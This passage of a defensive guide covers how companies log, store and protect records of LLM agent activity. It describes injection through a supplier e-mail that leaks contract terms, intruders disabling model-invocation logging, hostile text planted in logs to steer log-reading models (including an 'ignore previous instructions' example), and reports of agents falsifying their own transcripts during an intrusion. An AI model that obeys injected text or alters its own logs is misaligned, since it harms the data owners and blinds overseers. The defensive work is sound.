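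The flaw matters most when investigators need to show that something did not happen. Suppose an employee leaves for a competitor, and the company checks whether he used Copilot to read its price lists. Before the fix, he could have done so without the price lists appearing in the audit record, and he needed no technical skill to keep them out. Missing files would also have made the upper bound of 23 exposed documents too low, and nothing in the log would have shown that they were missing.

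Fixing the software doesn't restore the records it failed to make. Companies that had relied on these logs to close investigations or answer auditors had reason to look again, but without a notice from Microsoft they could easily have been unaware of the gap. As with EchoLeak, they couldn't have added the missing records themselves.

### Platforms against the responder's questions

The table assumes the customer has switched on the logs described above. The Bedrock column includes CloudTrail and also applies broadly to Vertex AI.

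| Question | OpenTelemetry | Amazon Bedrock | Azure OpenAI | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | Conversation, if the library has its ID; user only in a custom field | Harness's role; employee only if the harness adds a tag | Employee only if the application supplies an ID | User's account |
| What did the model read? | Full messages, after opt-in | Full request | Prompt, if a test confirms that the log contains it | Items accessed, with possible omissions before the August 2025 fix |
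| What did it do? | Tool names; arguments and results after opt-in | Tool calls the model requested, and results reported back to it | Tool calls only if the log contains the text | Type of interaction and items involved |
| With what authority? | Custom fields only | Role that called the model, but not the account that ran the tool | Application must record it | User's account, but no reason for each access |
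| What data left? | Answer and tool arguments, after opt-in | Answer and requested arguments, but no proof of delivery | Answer, if the log contains it | Answer text, if separately retained |
| Who else is affected? | Search of stored text, within the traces that sampling kept | Search of each account and Region | Search of the workspace, 30 days back by default | Search by user or file |
| Is it still happening? | New spans with the same content | New entries, except for calls through `bedrock-mantle` | New entries in the workspace | New audit records |

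The row on authority is the weakest. Bedrock's record of a role shows that the harness was allowed to call a model, but not whether the assistant was allowed to e-mail clause 8 to an outsider. The most useful line in the record of call C is that rule 2 allowed the message without testing the recipient. Neither OpenTelemetry nor Bedrock would supply that line, so the company's own harness has to write it.

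### Translation into security schemas

Security teams usually search logs from many systems in one place, so they translate the records into a common schema, a fixed set of field names and meanings. Two widely used schemas are the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which several security and cloud companies develop together, and the Elastic Common Schema (ECS), from the search and security company Elastic. ECS puts a user's name in `user.name` and the IP address a request came from in `source.ip`.

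The translation makes searches much simpler, but it can hide differences in meaning. These three records all describe the purchasing request.

| Original record | Value placed in the user field | What the value means |
|---|---|---|
| Application's log | Employee 2291 | Person who typed the request |
| Bedrock's log | Harness's role | Program that called the model |
| Mail server's log | `svc-assistant` | Account that sent the message |

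A search for employee 2291's activity would find only the application's record. A search for `svc-assistant` would find the message with the price terms, along with thousands of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that in research systems, too, giving records a uniform structure doesn't guarantee that the same field means the same thing in each.

Other details may have no matching field. The harness's record separates the arguments the model proposed from those the harness executed, and it gives each piece of context a position. A translator with only one field for arguments must drop one version or put it in a custom field that standard searches won't cover. The positions may be lost, along with the evidence that the supplier's e-mail came before the request to send mail.

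Most of the translation methods in the survey use hand-written rules for each source, so they need new rules whenever a source has an unsupported format. The experimental system FOAP uses a language model to help with the translation instead. It handles changing formats better, but in its own tests it succeeded less often as the events became more varied. FOAP also keeps the original event beside the translated one, which is sensible with any method because responders can use the translated version to find a suspicious event and then read the original to establish what happened.

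### Changes to logging as security events

When Sysdig investigated LLMjacking, the use of stolen cloud credentials to run models, in 2024, it found attackers requesting Bedrock's logging configuration. This configuration shows whether the account's owner will be able to read the attackers' prompts.

Bedrock has three operations for this configuration, and an intruder can use all of them.

| Operation | Legitimate use | Use by an intruder |
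|---|---|---|
| `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | Checking that logging is on | Finding out whether anyone records the prompts |
| `PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | Enabling or changing logging | Sending the log somewhere nobody looks |
| `DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | Removing a test set-up | Switching off the log |

detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a copy of a detection rule from Elastic, raises an alert when someone deletes or overwrites the configuration. The rule's description explains that a single such call can disable every other alert that relies on the content of Bedrock's requests. The alert therefore has to use another log, and CloudTrail fits because it records the administrative call.

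According to the description, an intruder could redirect the log to storage he controls. AWS supports only destinations in the same account and Region, so he couldn't send the log directly to a bucket (a storage folder in S3) in his own account. He could use an unmonitored bucket in the victim's account, or create one there if the stolen credentials allow it. He could also leave logging on but deselect text, since customers choose separately whether to log text, images, embeddings and video. An alert should therefore compare the whole new configuration with the approved one, because checking only that logging is on would miss both changes.

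Reads of the logging configuration need a less strict rule, because administrators and compliance tools make them routinely. A read by the purchasing assistant's own role is suspicious, because the assistant's work never requires checking how the company logs its calls. A read followed within minutes by a burst of model calls from a new network address is even more suspicious.

An intruder can achieve the same effect on other platforms. In Azure, they can remove the setting that sends records to the workspace or shorten the retention period. In an application that uses OpenTelemetry, they can change an environment variable or raise the share of traces that the sampler discards. The harness should log its effective settings every time it starts, and the company should treat any unexplained change as a possible attack, even though it may turn out to be a developer cutting costs.

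Configuration alerts still miss a harness that moves from `bedrock-runtime` to `bedrock-mantle`, because no logging setting changes. The company can catch this by comparing the provider's usage figures with the number of entries in its invocation log. If the provider reports 10,000 model calls in a day and the log has 200, some calls are bypassing the log.

### An order for switching things on

A company starting from the default settings can take the following steps in order. The early steps need little new code, and each protects the records that later steps produce or helps responders interpret them.

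1. **Log administrative calls, and set alerts on logging changes.** On Amazon this means CloudTrail. Without it, an intruder can undo every later step, and nobody will know when the records stopped or who stopped them.
2. **Enable the provider's log of model calls.** The company should cover every account and Region in which someone could run a model, or block the Regions it doesn't use. On Bedrock it should add an S3 location for entries above 100 KB, and on Azure it should extend the 30-day retention on the same day. The log may hold confidential text from the first call, so the company has to restrict who can read it beforehand.
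3. **Attach the user and session to each call.** A few lines in the harness can put these into Bedrock's tags, Azure's security context and OpenTelemetry's conversation ID. Nobody can reliably add them to old entries later.
4. **Write the tool-call record in the harness.** It needs the executed arguments, the policy rule and any approval, which the platform logs mostly lack. If the application can send mail or move money, this step should come before launch.
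5. **Enable OpenTelemetry's opt-in fields.** Document identifiers come first because they take little space and narrow down a leak. The text of messages can follow once the company has a separate store for it. Where the provider's log already contains the full requests, a reference to the matching entry may be enough.
6. **Translate the records into the security team's schema.** By this point the team can see which details have no matching field and keep the originals for them. A company that starts with the schema risks logging only what fits into it.

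Teams can swap steps 4 and 5 if their application only searches documents and answers questions, with no tools that change or send anything, because incident responders will be least certain about what the model read.

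## Storing the records: content, privacy, retention and protection against tampering

When these logs are on, the company stores a second copy of much of what its staff read and write. The purchasing assistant's log contains a supplier's e-mail, a contract's price terms and whatever the employee typed in session 881. Responders may need all of it, but until they do it is mostly a liability, because a thief who gets into the log can read this material without breaking into the mailboxes or the document store.

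### Five ways to store a piece of text

The harness can store the full text, a copy with the sensitive parts removed, a plain or keyed fingerprint of the text, or a pointer to the original.

The fingerprints are hashes, 64-character strings that a function such as SHA-256 calculates from text of any length. Nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the text.

But anyone can guess a text, hash the guess and compare it with the stored hash. This is easy for a short value, though impractical for a whole e-mail. There are about 100,000 prices between 0.01 and 999.99 euros, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second. Telephone numbers, staff numbers and many e-mail addresses are nearly as easy to guess.

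A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so a thief who has the log but not the key can't test guesses. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. But outsiders can't check a match without the key. If the supplier's lawyer wants to verify one, the company has to give him the key, and he could then test guesses against every other record that uses it.

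Redaction software replaces names, addresses and numbers with placeholders, which can easily remove evidence. If it replaces every e-mail address in the supplier's message with "[ADDRESS]", the hidden instruction stays in the log but the attacker's address is gone. Giving each address its own numbered placeholder, used wherever that address appears, would at least show that the outgoing message was sent to the address in the e-mail. Companies should also avoid storing redacted text next to a plain hash of the original. If only a price is missing and it has 100,000 possible values, a thief can insert each one and hash the result until it matches.

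| Stored form | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What a thief learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Exact wording, including details nobody planned to look for | Who wrote it, without a source field | Everything |
| Redacted text | Wording around the removed parts | Removed values, perhaps including the attacker's address | Whatever the software missed |
| Plain hash | That a text somebody still has is identical to the logged one | Anything about a text nobody has, or about a near match | Short or guessable values |
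| Keyed hash | The same, for holders of the key | The same, and nothing at all without the key | Which records contain the same text |
| Pointer | Which original the model received, and where it was | Whether the original has changed since | Names and locations of documents |

### Metadata first, or full capture

Some practitioners would log metadata about the text and omit the text itself or store it elsewhere. Singh and Nagdev's advice on sensitive prompts and OpenTelemetry's default settings are both consistent with this approach. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder for agent actions that omits the model's written reasoning. They argue that the reasoning varies in form between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may prohibit logging it.

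Their caution makes practical sense because responders may never read more than a few dozen of a million model calls a day, and storing the text of the rest exposes it without helping an investigation. Metadata also gives responders much of what they need in the purchasing case. The tool-call record identifies the outside recipient, and the context record identifies e-mail 30177, which a responder can open in the mailbox to find the white text.

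That works only while the e-mail is still in the mailbox. If the employee has deleted it, the responder has only a fingerprint and can't recover the text. Supporters of full capture can also point out that attackers choose their own wording, so developers can't decide in advance which details need a field. With the full text, a responder can search every session for one odd phrase from the supplier's e-mail. The assistant's answers, the summaries written during compaction and the merged memory entries exist only in the application, so the log can't point to an original stored elsewhere.

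Metadata alone is not enough for an assistant that reads outside mail and can send messages. The company should also store the full text of anything that came from outside, anything the model wrote and anything that left the company. Its document store keeps old versions of contracts, so a pointer and a fingerprint are enough for clause 8. If the document store overwrote old versions, the company should store the full text of contracts too.

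### A split store

Both sides can have most of what they want if the company keeps a record store for the structured entries, which the security team searches every day, and a separate content store for the encrypted text, which almost nobody opens. The message with the price terms would be stored like this.

```
record store    call C, session 881, employee 2291, 09:41:09.6
                send_mail to terms@outside.example
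                mail-rules v3, rule 2: allow
                body: content 88130, keyed fingerprint 5e07b2

content store   88130: message body, encrypted
                readers: incident responders, two-person approval
                delete after 180 days
```

An analyst can find every message to a given address without reading any of them. To open item 88130, for example, the analyst must give an incident number and get a colleague's approval, and the record store logs both names. The record store also needs protection, because file names and access records can reveal sensitive information. Someone could learn a good deal from the file name "Plant closure, draft 2" and from the fact that someone in the legal department opened the file eleven times.

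Bindschaedler and colleagues separate records from text in the same way and encrypt each event's text with its own key. They derive the keys in two steps from one master secret, using a standard function called HKDF. K_t is the key for batch t, and k_{t,i} is the key for event i in that batch:

K_t = HKDF(master, t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, i)

An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets the keys for those three and can't derive the others. But if a court orders the company to hand over K_t, the recipient can derive every key in the batch.

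Deriving each item's key from a batch key also complicates deletion. Destroying a key makes the encrypted text unreadable, which is a convenient way to delete copies scattered over several backups. But if the company destroys only an item's key, k_{t,i}, the text can still be read by anyone who can derive that key again from the batch key, K_t. The company would have to destroy K_t as well, after re-encrypting anything else in the batch that it wants to keep. A company that expects to delete single items might prefer to generate a random key for each, although it would then have to store a great many keys.

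### Why sampling fails

A random sample of calls measures performance almost as well as a full log. Suppose an application makes a million calls a day and keeps records of 1 per cent of them. If response times have a standard deviation of one second, the average over the 10,000 sampled calls has a standard error of 1/√10,000, or a hundredth of a second, which is too small for anyone running the service to notice.

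An investigator needs particular sessions, such as the nine in the invented breach that sent data out of the company. At 1 per cent sampling of whole sessions, the chance of having kept at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6 per cent

So in more than nine cases out of ten, the log would contain no trace of the leak. Keeping half of all sessions would make it very likely that at least one of the nine is kept, but the responder needs all nine to work out which documents the supplier may have obtained, and the chance of keeping them all would be 0.5⁹, about 0.2 per cent.

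Some samplers wait until a request finishes and keep only the slow and failed ones, so they would have missed the purchasing request, which was neither. A better rule would keep every session that sent something to an outside address, but it would still discard the session three weeks earlier in which an instruction entered the assistant's memory, because that session sent nothing outside the company.

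### How much space the records need

A call with a context of about 6,000 tokens contains roughly 25 KB of text. Ten structured records per call is a generous allowance, and Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record. At these sizes, a million calls a day produce the following volumes.

| | Per call | Per day | In 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 25 KB | 25 GB | 4.5 TB |
| Structured records | 5.2 KB | 5.2 GB | 0.94 TB |

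A fairly small company could manage that. The text would fit on one large hard disk, although storing it with a monitoring service that indexes every word can be expensive, because these services usually charge by volume. The split store also helps limit this cost, because only the records need fast search.

The estimate depends heavily on context length, since one call late in a long session can contain 400 KB. Much of this repeats from one call to the next, and a content store that files each piece under its fingerprint saves it only once. If 10 KB of every 25 KB call is the same standing instructions and tool descriptions, the daily volume drops from 25 GB to about 15 GB. Deletion then needs more care, because two sessions may share an item and the store has to keep it until the later of their deletion dates.

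Agents that operate a screen need far more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving full screenshots takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand recorded steps, compared with about half a megabyte for text records with pointers. The company can't capture the screenshots later, because the screen will have changed.

### How long to keep them

The time an incident can go unnoticed is a more useful basis for setting retention than cost or a platform's default, which companies often use. In August 2026, OpenAI learned of an access that had taken place on 18 June, six to eleven weeks earlier. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. Because disclosure comes after discovery, those breaches went unnoticed for at most three to four months. Two cases are too few for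 an average, but both companies know these systems better than almost anyone, so a manufacturer with a small security team shouldn't count on noticing an incident faster.

The records also have to reach back beyond the incident to its cause. A minimum retention period R is therefore the sum of three delays:

R = (cause to effect) + (effect to discovery) + (discovery to preservation)

For the memory attack, the first period is 21 days. Adding 120 days until someone notices and 14 until the team has worked out what to preserve makes R 155 days. Keeping records for 90 days would at best have preserved those of the leak, and only if someone had noticed it early. Keeping them for 180 days leaves a margin of 25 days.

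The two stores can have different retention periods. Records are small and less sensitive, so keeping them for a year is reasonable, while the company might delete the text after 180 days. After that, a responder could still establish that the assistant sent a message to the outside address and which documents were in its context, but no longer what the message said. But the company needs to keep any text that fed a memory entry for as long as the entry exists. It also needs a way to suspend automatic deletion as soon as someone suspects an incident.

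### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An assistant that summarises suppliers' e-mails is probably not high-risk, but the same harness very likely would be if the company used it to rank job applicants.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, says the records should help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring after it comes onto the market, and let the companies that use it monitor its operation. The article sets specific minimum fields only for certain biometric systems,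 so it does not specifically require logging of retrieved passages or tool arguments. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it also does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, those who develop a system and put it into use under their own name, as a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. A company that builds its own hiring assistant on somebody else's model can be both provider and deployer. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so they don't oblige a customer to keep records that a vendor never hands over.

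None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

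Data protection law already limits what a company may log and how long it may keep it. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, a company needs a specific purpose for storing personal data, may store only what that purpose requires, and must delete the data when the purpose has lapsed. The GDPR recognises network security as a reason for processing personal data, so a security log is defensible. A log that managers also use to see who works slowly is much harder to defend. A keyed hash of a staff number still counts as personal data while the company holds the key. People can also ask to see what the company holds about them and, in some circumstances, to have it deleted, so the company must be able to find any one person's text in the content store.

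Article 26's six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, particularly data protection law, so data protection law prevails where the two conflict. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because the answer depends on the country, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata still identifies someone.

Some model providers also offer contracts under which they don't store prompts and answers after replying. This is good for privacy and leaves one fewer copy to steal, but the provider can't supply the text after an incident, so the company's own log becomes the only evidence of what the model received. The contract covers only the provider's systems. If the company then logs every prompt itself, it moves the data and the risk to its own systems. That may be the right decision, but the company should make it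 deliberately.

### Hash chains

A responder also has to know that nobody has altered the records. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record covers the fingerprint of the one before. If r_i is the content of record i, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the fingerprint is

h_i = H(r_i ‖ h_{i−1})

Here are the three tool calls of the purchasing request, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

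| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_mail`, e-mail 30177 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | `search_documents`, contract C-0417 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | `send_mail`, terms@outside.example | 7be2 | d905 |

Suppose an intruder changes the contract number in record 2 to that of a harmless contract. The fingerprint of record 2 is now 13f8, but record 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 7be2, so a checking program reports the mismatch. If the intruder deletes record 2, record 3 no longer matches record 1. Swapping two records also breaks the links.

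The chain is weakest at its end. Nothing follows record 3, so the intruder can delete it and leave a valid chain of two records, and record 3 is the one he would most like to remove. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain revealed every swap, and it revealed edits and deletions at every position except the last event.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can do more damage, because the hash function uses no secret. The intruder can change record 2, recalculate every later fingerprint and produce a false log that passes every check. The researchers also created ten such logs, and the hash chain alone detected none of them.

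A record's hash can change even when nobody has tampered with the record, because software may write the fields in a different order or a number as 14.2 instead of 14.20. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore convert each record to a fixed binary format before hashing it. For the same reason, the harness should hash each record before anyone translates it into the security team's schema.

The chain should cover only the record store. If it also covered the text, deleting one employee's message after 180 days would look like an attack. With the text stored separately, the company can delete item 88130 without altering the record that mentions it or breaking the chain.

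### Anchors outside the log

To detect a rewritten log, the company regularly copies the newest fingerprint to a place the intruder can't change. If it saved d905 there and the log now has a different fingerprint at that point, someone has altered the history. With this addition, the researchers' recorder detected all ten alternative histories.

The more often a company saves a copy of the newest fingerprint, the fewer records an intruder can rewrite unnoticed. At a million calls a day and ten records per call, the harness writes about 116 records a second, so saving a copy once a minute leaves at most about 7,000 records exposed.

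Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several kinds of anchor. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain sufficient if it is combined with write-once storage, which prevents changes and deletions for a set period. Two companies that agree on a neutral party can use a timestamping service or a public append-only log, like those browsers use to check website certificates. The researchers' own choice, a public blockchain, makes sense when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, based on measured use of a test network and assumed fees. They didn't test the cheaper alternatives against the blockchain. For the purchasing company, the obvious choice is write-once storage in a separate cloud account with a different administrator.

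The recorder also combines fingerprints in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until a batch of 100 records has a single fingerprint at the top. This structure, called a Merkle tree, allows the company to prove that one record belongs to the batch by supplying seven other fingerprints. The supplier's lawyers could verify the record of call C without seeing the other 99. The top fingerprint M_t is then chained to the result for the previous batch:

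R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

A missing batch therefore breaks the chain in the same way as a missing record.

Neither the chain nor the anchor can reveal an event that was never recorded. If a tool call bypasses the recorder, the chain has no gap, because the next record follows the previous one. An intruder who controls the machine that writes the log can also add false records that fit the chain. Records that the company anchored before the intrusion stay protected. For the rest, responders have to rely on logs kept elsewhere, such as the mail server's.

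### Who writes the record

The harness, not the model, has to write the log, and the log has to be stored where the agent cannot access it. An agent that can run commands on a computer can usually edit the files there, including its own log. It may do so because an injected instruction tells it to or because a clean record helps it finish its task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, all on a small scale.

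The harness sends its records to a separate service that accepts new entries but offers no way to change or delete old ones. The agent's tools have no credentials for that service. A different administrator runs it, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to both the application and its log.

According to Shah and Kathrotia, an attacker can still flood the harness with events, overflow the buffer in which records wait, or steer the agent towards an unlogged route. The harness should therefore count the records it drops and log the number. The company also has to decide in advance what happens when the log service is down. Holding mail until the record is safe annoys employees for a few minutes, but sending it anyway gives an attacker a reason to bring the service down. The agent can sensibly hold back actions that send or change something, and let searches continue while their records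 wait in a queue.

None of this slows the application noticeably. Shah and Kathrotia timed each of eight kinds of record 2,500 times, including the hash chain, and measured medians between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds. The slowest was the compaction record, which compares the identifiers before and after compaction. Ten of these would take less than a millisecond in a request that took 3.1 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event. The one event in a hundred that closes a batch and signs the blockchain entry took about 30 milliseconds, but that step can run in the background.

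Both tests ran Python prototypes on mostly artificial workloads, and their figures exclude the time needed to send records over a network. Checking the content takes much longer. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that scans each call before execution, which adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and any check that needs a model adds a model call.

### The log as a target

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was accessible from the internet without a password. It held over a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys. According to Wiz, the exposure also allowed full control over the database, so anyone who connected could have altered the logs as well as read them. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the problem.

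An application log collects text from places with different permissions. Only purchasing, legal and accounts may read the supplier's contract, but anyone who can search the content store can find clause 8 there. The content store should therefore apply each item's sensitivity label from the application. The harness should remove passwords, keys and login tokens before it writes anything.

Attackers can also use logging to steal data. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a test of attacks through log text, mentions earlier work in which injected instructions made agents send data out through their logging tools. An agent that can choose what to log and where is exposed to this attack, which is one more reason for the harness to write the log itself, to a fixed destination.

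### Hostile text in the log

A log that works properly contains the supplier's hidden instruction word for word. Security teams increasingly use models to read their logs. The instruction then enters the context of a model that may have wider permissions than the purchasing assistant had.

Attackers need no special access to plant text in logs, since applications routinely write users' input into error messages. Shah planted 32 hostile texts in realistic Amazon cloud logs, gave eight models available in April 2026 tools that could run commands, and asked them to investigate problems. The test harness intercepted the commands. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the instructions told the models to report their findings and not to fix anything, the rate fell to zero for most models, but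 Llama still complied in 30 per cent of trials.

Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from acting dangerously. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72 per cent of trials, yet in 19 per cent it ran dangerous commands that it had devised itself. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts without the log formatting around them. Newer models may resist better, but results varied too much between models tested in the same week to assume so.

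A model that can't run commands can still mislead the people who read its reports. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, had GPT-4o-mini classify log entries containing planted text, summarise them and recommend a response. Across all combinations of attack and task, the planted text succeeded in 26.6 per cent of cases without a defence and in 11.8 per cent with the strongest of three defences. A plain order to ignore previous instructions never changed a classification, but text that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator made the undefended model classify 68 per cent of malicious entries as benign.

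Summaries were the worst case. Text that imitated the end of the log and then added a verdict succeeded in 96 per cent of undefended trials. The model usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling the entry benign, so a program that checks for the word "benign" wouldn't detect this. Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model on synthetic logs, so the percentages themselves won't carry over to other systems.

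The defences resemble those for the purchasing assistant. A model that reads logs should have read-only tools, as Shah recommends, and a person should approve any action that changes a system. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes small programs to search the logs. The system blocks outgoing network access while the programs run, and the paper suggests that people review them before they run on critical sources. Pandey and Bhujang propose that the model cite the fields behind any judgement that an entry is harmless, so that an analyst can look them up.

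The log viewer should display stored text without formatting, with web addresses visible but inactive. If it renders the formatting in a stored answer, it will load any image the answer contains. An answer from an attack like EchoLeak would then send the same data to the attacker again, from the security analyst's computer.

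## Testing whether the records can answer an investigator's questions

A company can store its records safely for 180 days and discover only during its first incident that responders can't answer their questions from them. In 2026, two research teams tested agent logs for this problem. One planted faults in agent runs and tried to trace them, and the other checked whether a log supported the answers that models drew from it. A company can use both methods in a drill on its own assistant.

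### Planted faults and four kinds of log

Shah and Kathrotia built a harness that writes a record whenever content moves between the model's context, the session history, memory and the outside world. They ran it through 240 multi-step sequences. Half had no fault but included approved high-risk actions, compactions and hand-overs to sub-agents. The other 120, the faulty runs described earlier, had one fault each, with 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault.

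| Planted fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Outside text gives the agent an order and carries a forged note about its own source |
| Dropped condition | Compaction loses a condition that the user set |
| Inflated memory | Merging memory entries gives a claim more authority than its source had |
| Reused approval | The agent returns to an earlier state and uses the same approval again |
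| Incomplete rollback | The harness undoes a step, but the model's server keeps traces of it |
| Sub-agent violation | A sub-agent exceeds its permissions or mishandles untrusted data |

A rollback returns an agent to an earlier state after a failed step. It can be incomplete because the server running the model may keep a working copy of the context, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the same text. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open models in which leftovers in this cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. A record of the context in such a request would be accurate but would lack the text that changed the decision.

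The researchers then tried to detect and trace the faults using four kinds of log. "Right step" in the table means they found the exact step where the fault began. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Log | Faults caught | False alarms | F1 score | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style traces | 28 of 120 (23.3%) | 42 of 120 (35.0%) | 29.5% | 13 of 120 (10.8%) |
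| Tool calls only | 20 (16.7%) | 0 | 28.6% | 20 (16.7%) |
| New records, checked without a model | 110 (91.7%) | 0 | 95.7% | 110 (91.7%) |
| New records, with model checks too | 118 (98.3%) | 0 | 99.2% | 118 (98.3%) |

The F1 score combines two figures. Recall is the share of faults that a method catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The OpenTelemetry-style traces raised 28 real alarms and 42 false ones:

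precision = 28 / (28 + 42) = 40%

recall = 28 / 120 = 23.3%

F1 = 2 × 0.400 × 0.233 / (0.400 + 0.233) = 29.5%

The tool-call log has almost the same F1 score as the traces, but a security team would find it much easier to use because it raises far fewer false alarms. Suppose the purchasing company's assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and ten of them contain a fault. At the measured rates, the traces would produce about two real alarms and 3,500 false ones. The tool-call log would also catch about two faults, with few or no false alarms. However, even zero false alarms in 120 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5 per cent, or 250 a day.

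The traces produced so many false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, which made approved and unapproved payments look the same. Kekatos and colleagues had the same problem when they replayed stored agent runs. The tool-call log missed faults that arise between tool calls, such as a tainted memory entry or a reused approval. The new records without model checks missed only ten runs. In those runs, compaction had paraphrased a user's condition and lost its meaning but kept every identifier that a program could look for.

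### How much the experiment proves

In each of three tests, Shah and Kathrotia removed a group of fields from the full record. The test without source links produced the drop to 48.3 per cent mentioned earlier.

| Removed from the record | Right step | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 of 120 (98.3%) | – |
| Identifiers, fingerprints and labels that link content to its sources | 58 (48.3%) | 60 |
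| Approvals, and links between saved states and the server's cache | 78 (65.0%) | 40 |
| Comparison of the text before and after a rewrite | 100 (83.3%) | 18 |

The losses add up to exactly 118 and correspond to whole kinds of fault: 60 runs are three kinds, 40 are two, and 18 are one kind minus the two runs that the full record had already missed. Each planted fault therefore seems to have left its evidence in just one group of fields. If so, the source links ranked as the most important group because three of the six kinds of fault depended on them, and a different choice of faults would have produced a different ranking.

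The overall score of 98.3 per cent has the same weakness, since it measures only how well the record reveals faults that its own designers planted in artificial runs. The designers acknowledge that it still needs testing on production model workloads. The comparison also doesn't show that OpenTelemetry is unsuitable as a format, because the new records can be sent as OpenTelemetry spans. A team that adds approvals and source labels as custom fields should miss fewer faults than the baseline did.

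An independent test supports the main point. Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 agent traces for *TelemetrySuffBench*, including 216 with a fault that shows only later. In these, an early step picks a valid reference to the wrong record, later steps work correctly on that record, and a final check reports the mismatch. The purchasing assistant would make this mistake if it chose the wrong supplier's contract at the start and then compared every clause correctly.

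Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read the traces. When given only the fields with a direct OpenTelemetry equivalent, they detected almost every failure, with F1 scores of at least 99.5 per cent. But they found the step where the failure began in at most 0.5 per cent of cases, and nearly always picked the step where the damage appeared instead. With the full trace, they found the right step in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

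Detection was much easier here than in Shah and Kathrotia's runs because each faulty trace ended with a failed check. The purchasing request ended with a delivered message and a satisfied employee, so Shah and Kathrotia's lower detection figures are more realistic for attacks of that kind.

Zhu and Pu also removed one kind of information at a time. Without the content of the agent's decisions, no model found the right step in any trace. The design partly guarantees this result, since the traces come in pairs that become identical once the decision is removed. Removing the table that connects references to records lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points. Removing the tools' inputs and outputs did not lower accuracy for four of the five models, and sometimes raised it, perhaps because the models had less detail to draw them towards a later step.

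Naturally occurring failures are harder to trace. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Its best method for reading a stored trace found the decisive step in 30 per cent of them. This fell to 19 per cent without the inputs each agent had received, and to 17 per cent without the agents' settings and other metadata as well. The five models in Zhu and Pu's test read 218 of the same runs and found the step in 10 to 24 per cent. When Zhu and Pu blacked out the text and left only identifiers, types and links, the models found the step in none of the runs. A company that stores only metadata should expect the same difficulty in explaining why its assistant acted, even if it can tell from the metadata what the assistant did.

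### A correct answer without support

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, introduced the bank transfer and its citation "in-3". The agent in that case reads a bill from a file, then sends money to the account number on the bill. Before the transfer it writes a short explanation and cites "in-3" as its basis. An investigator might ask three things about the account number:

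1. Did the user's request contain it?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

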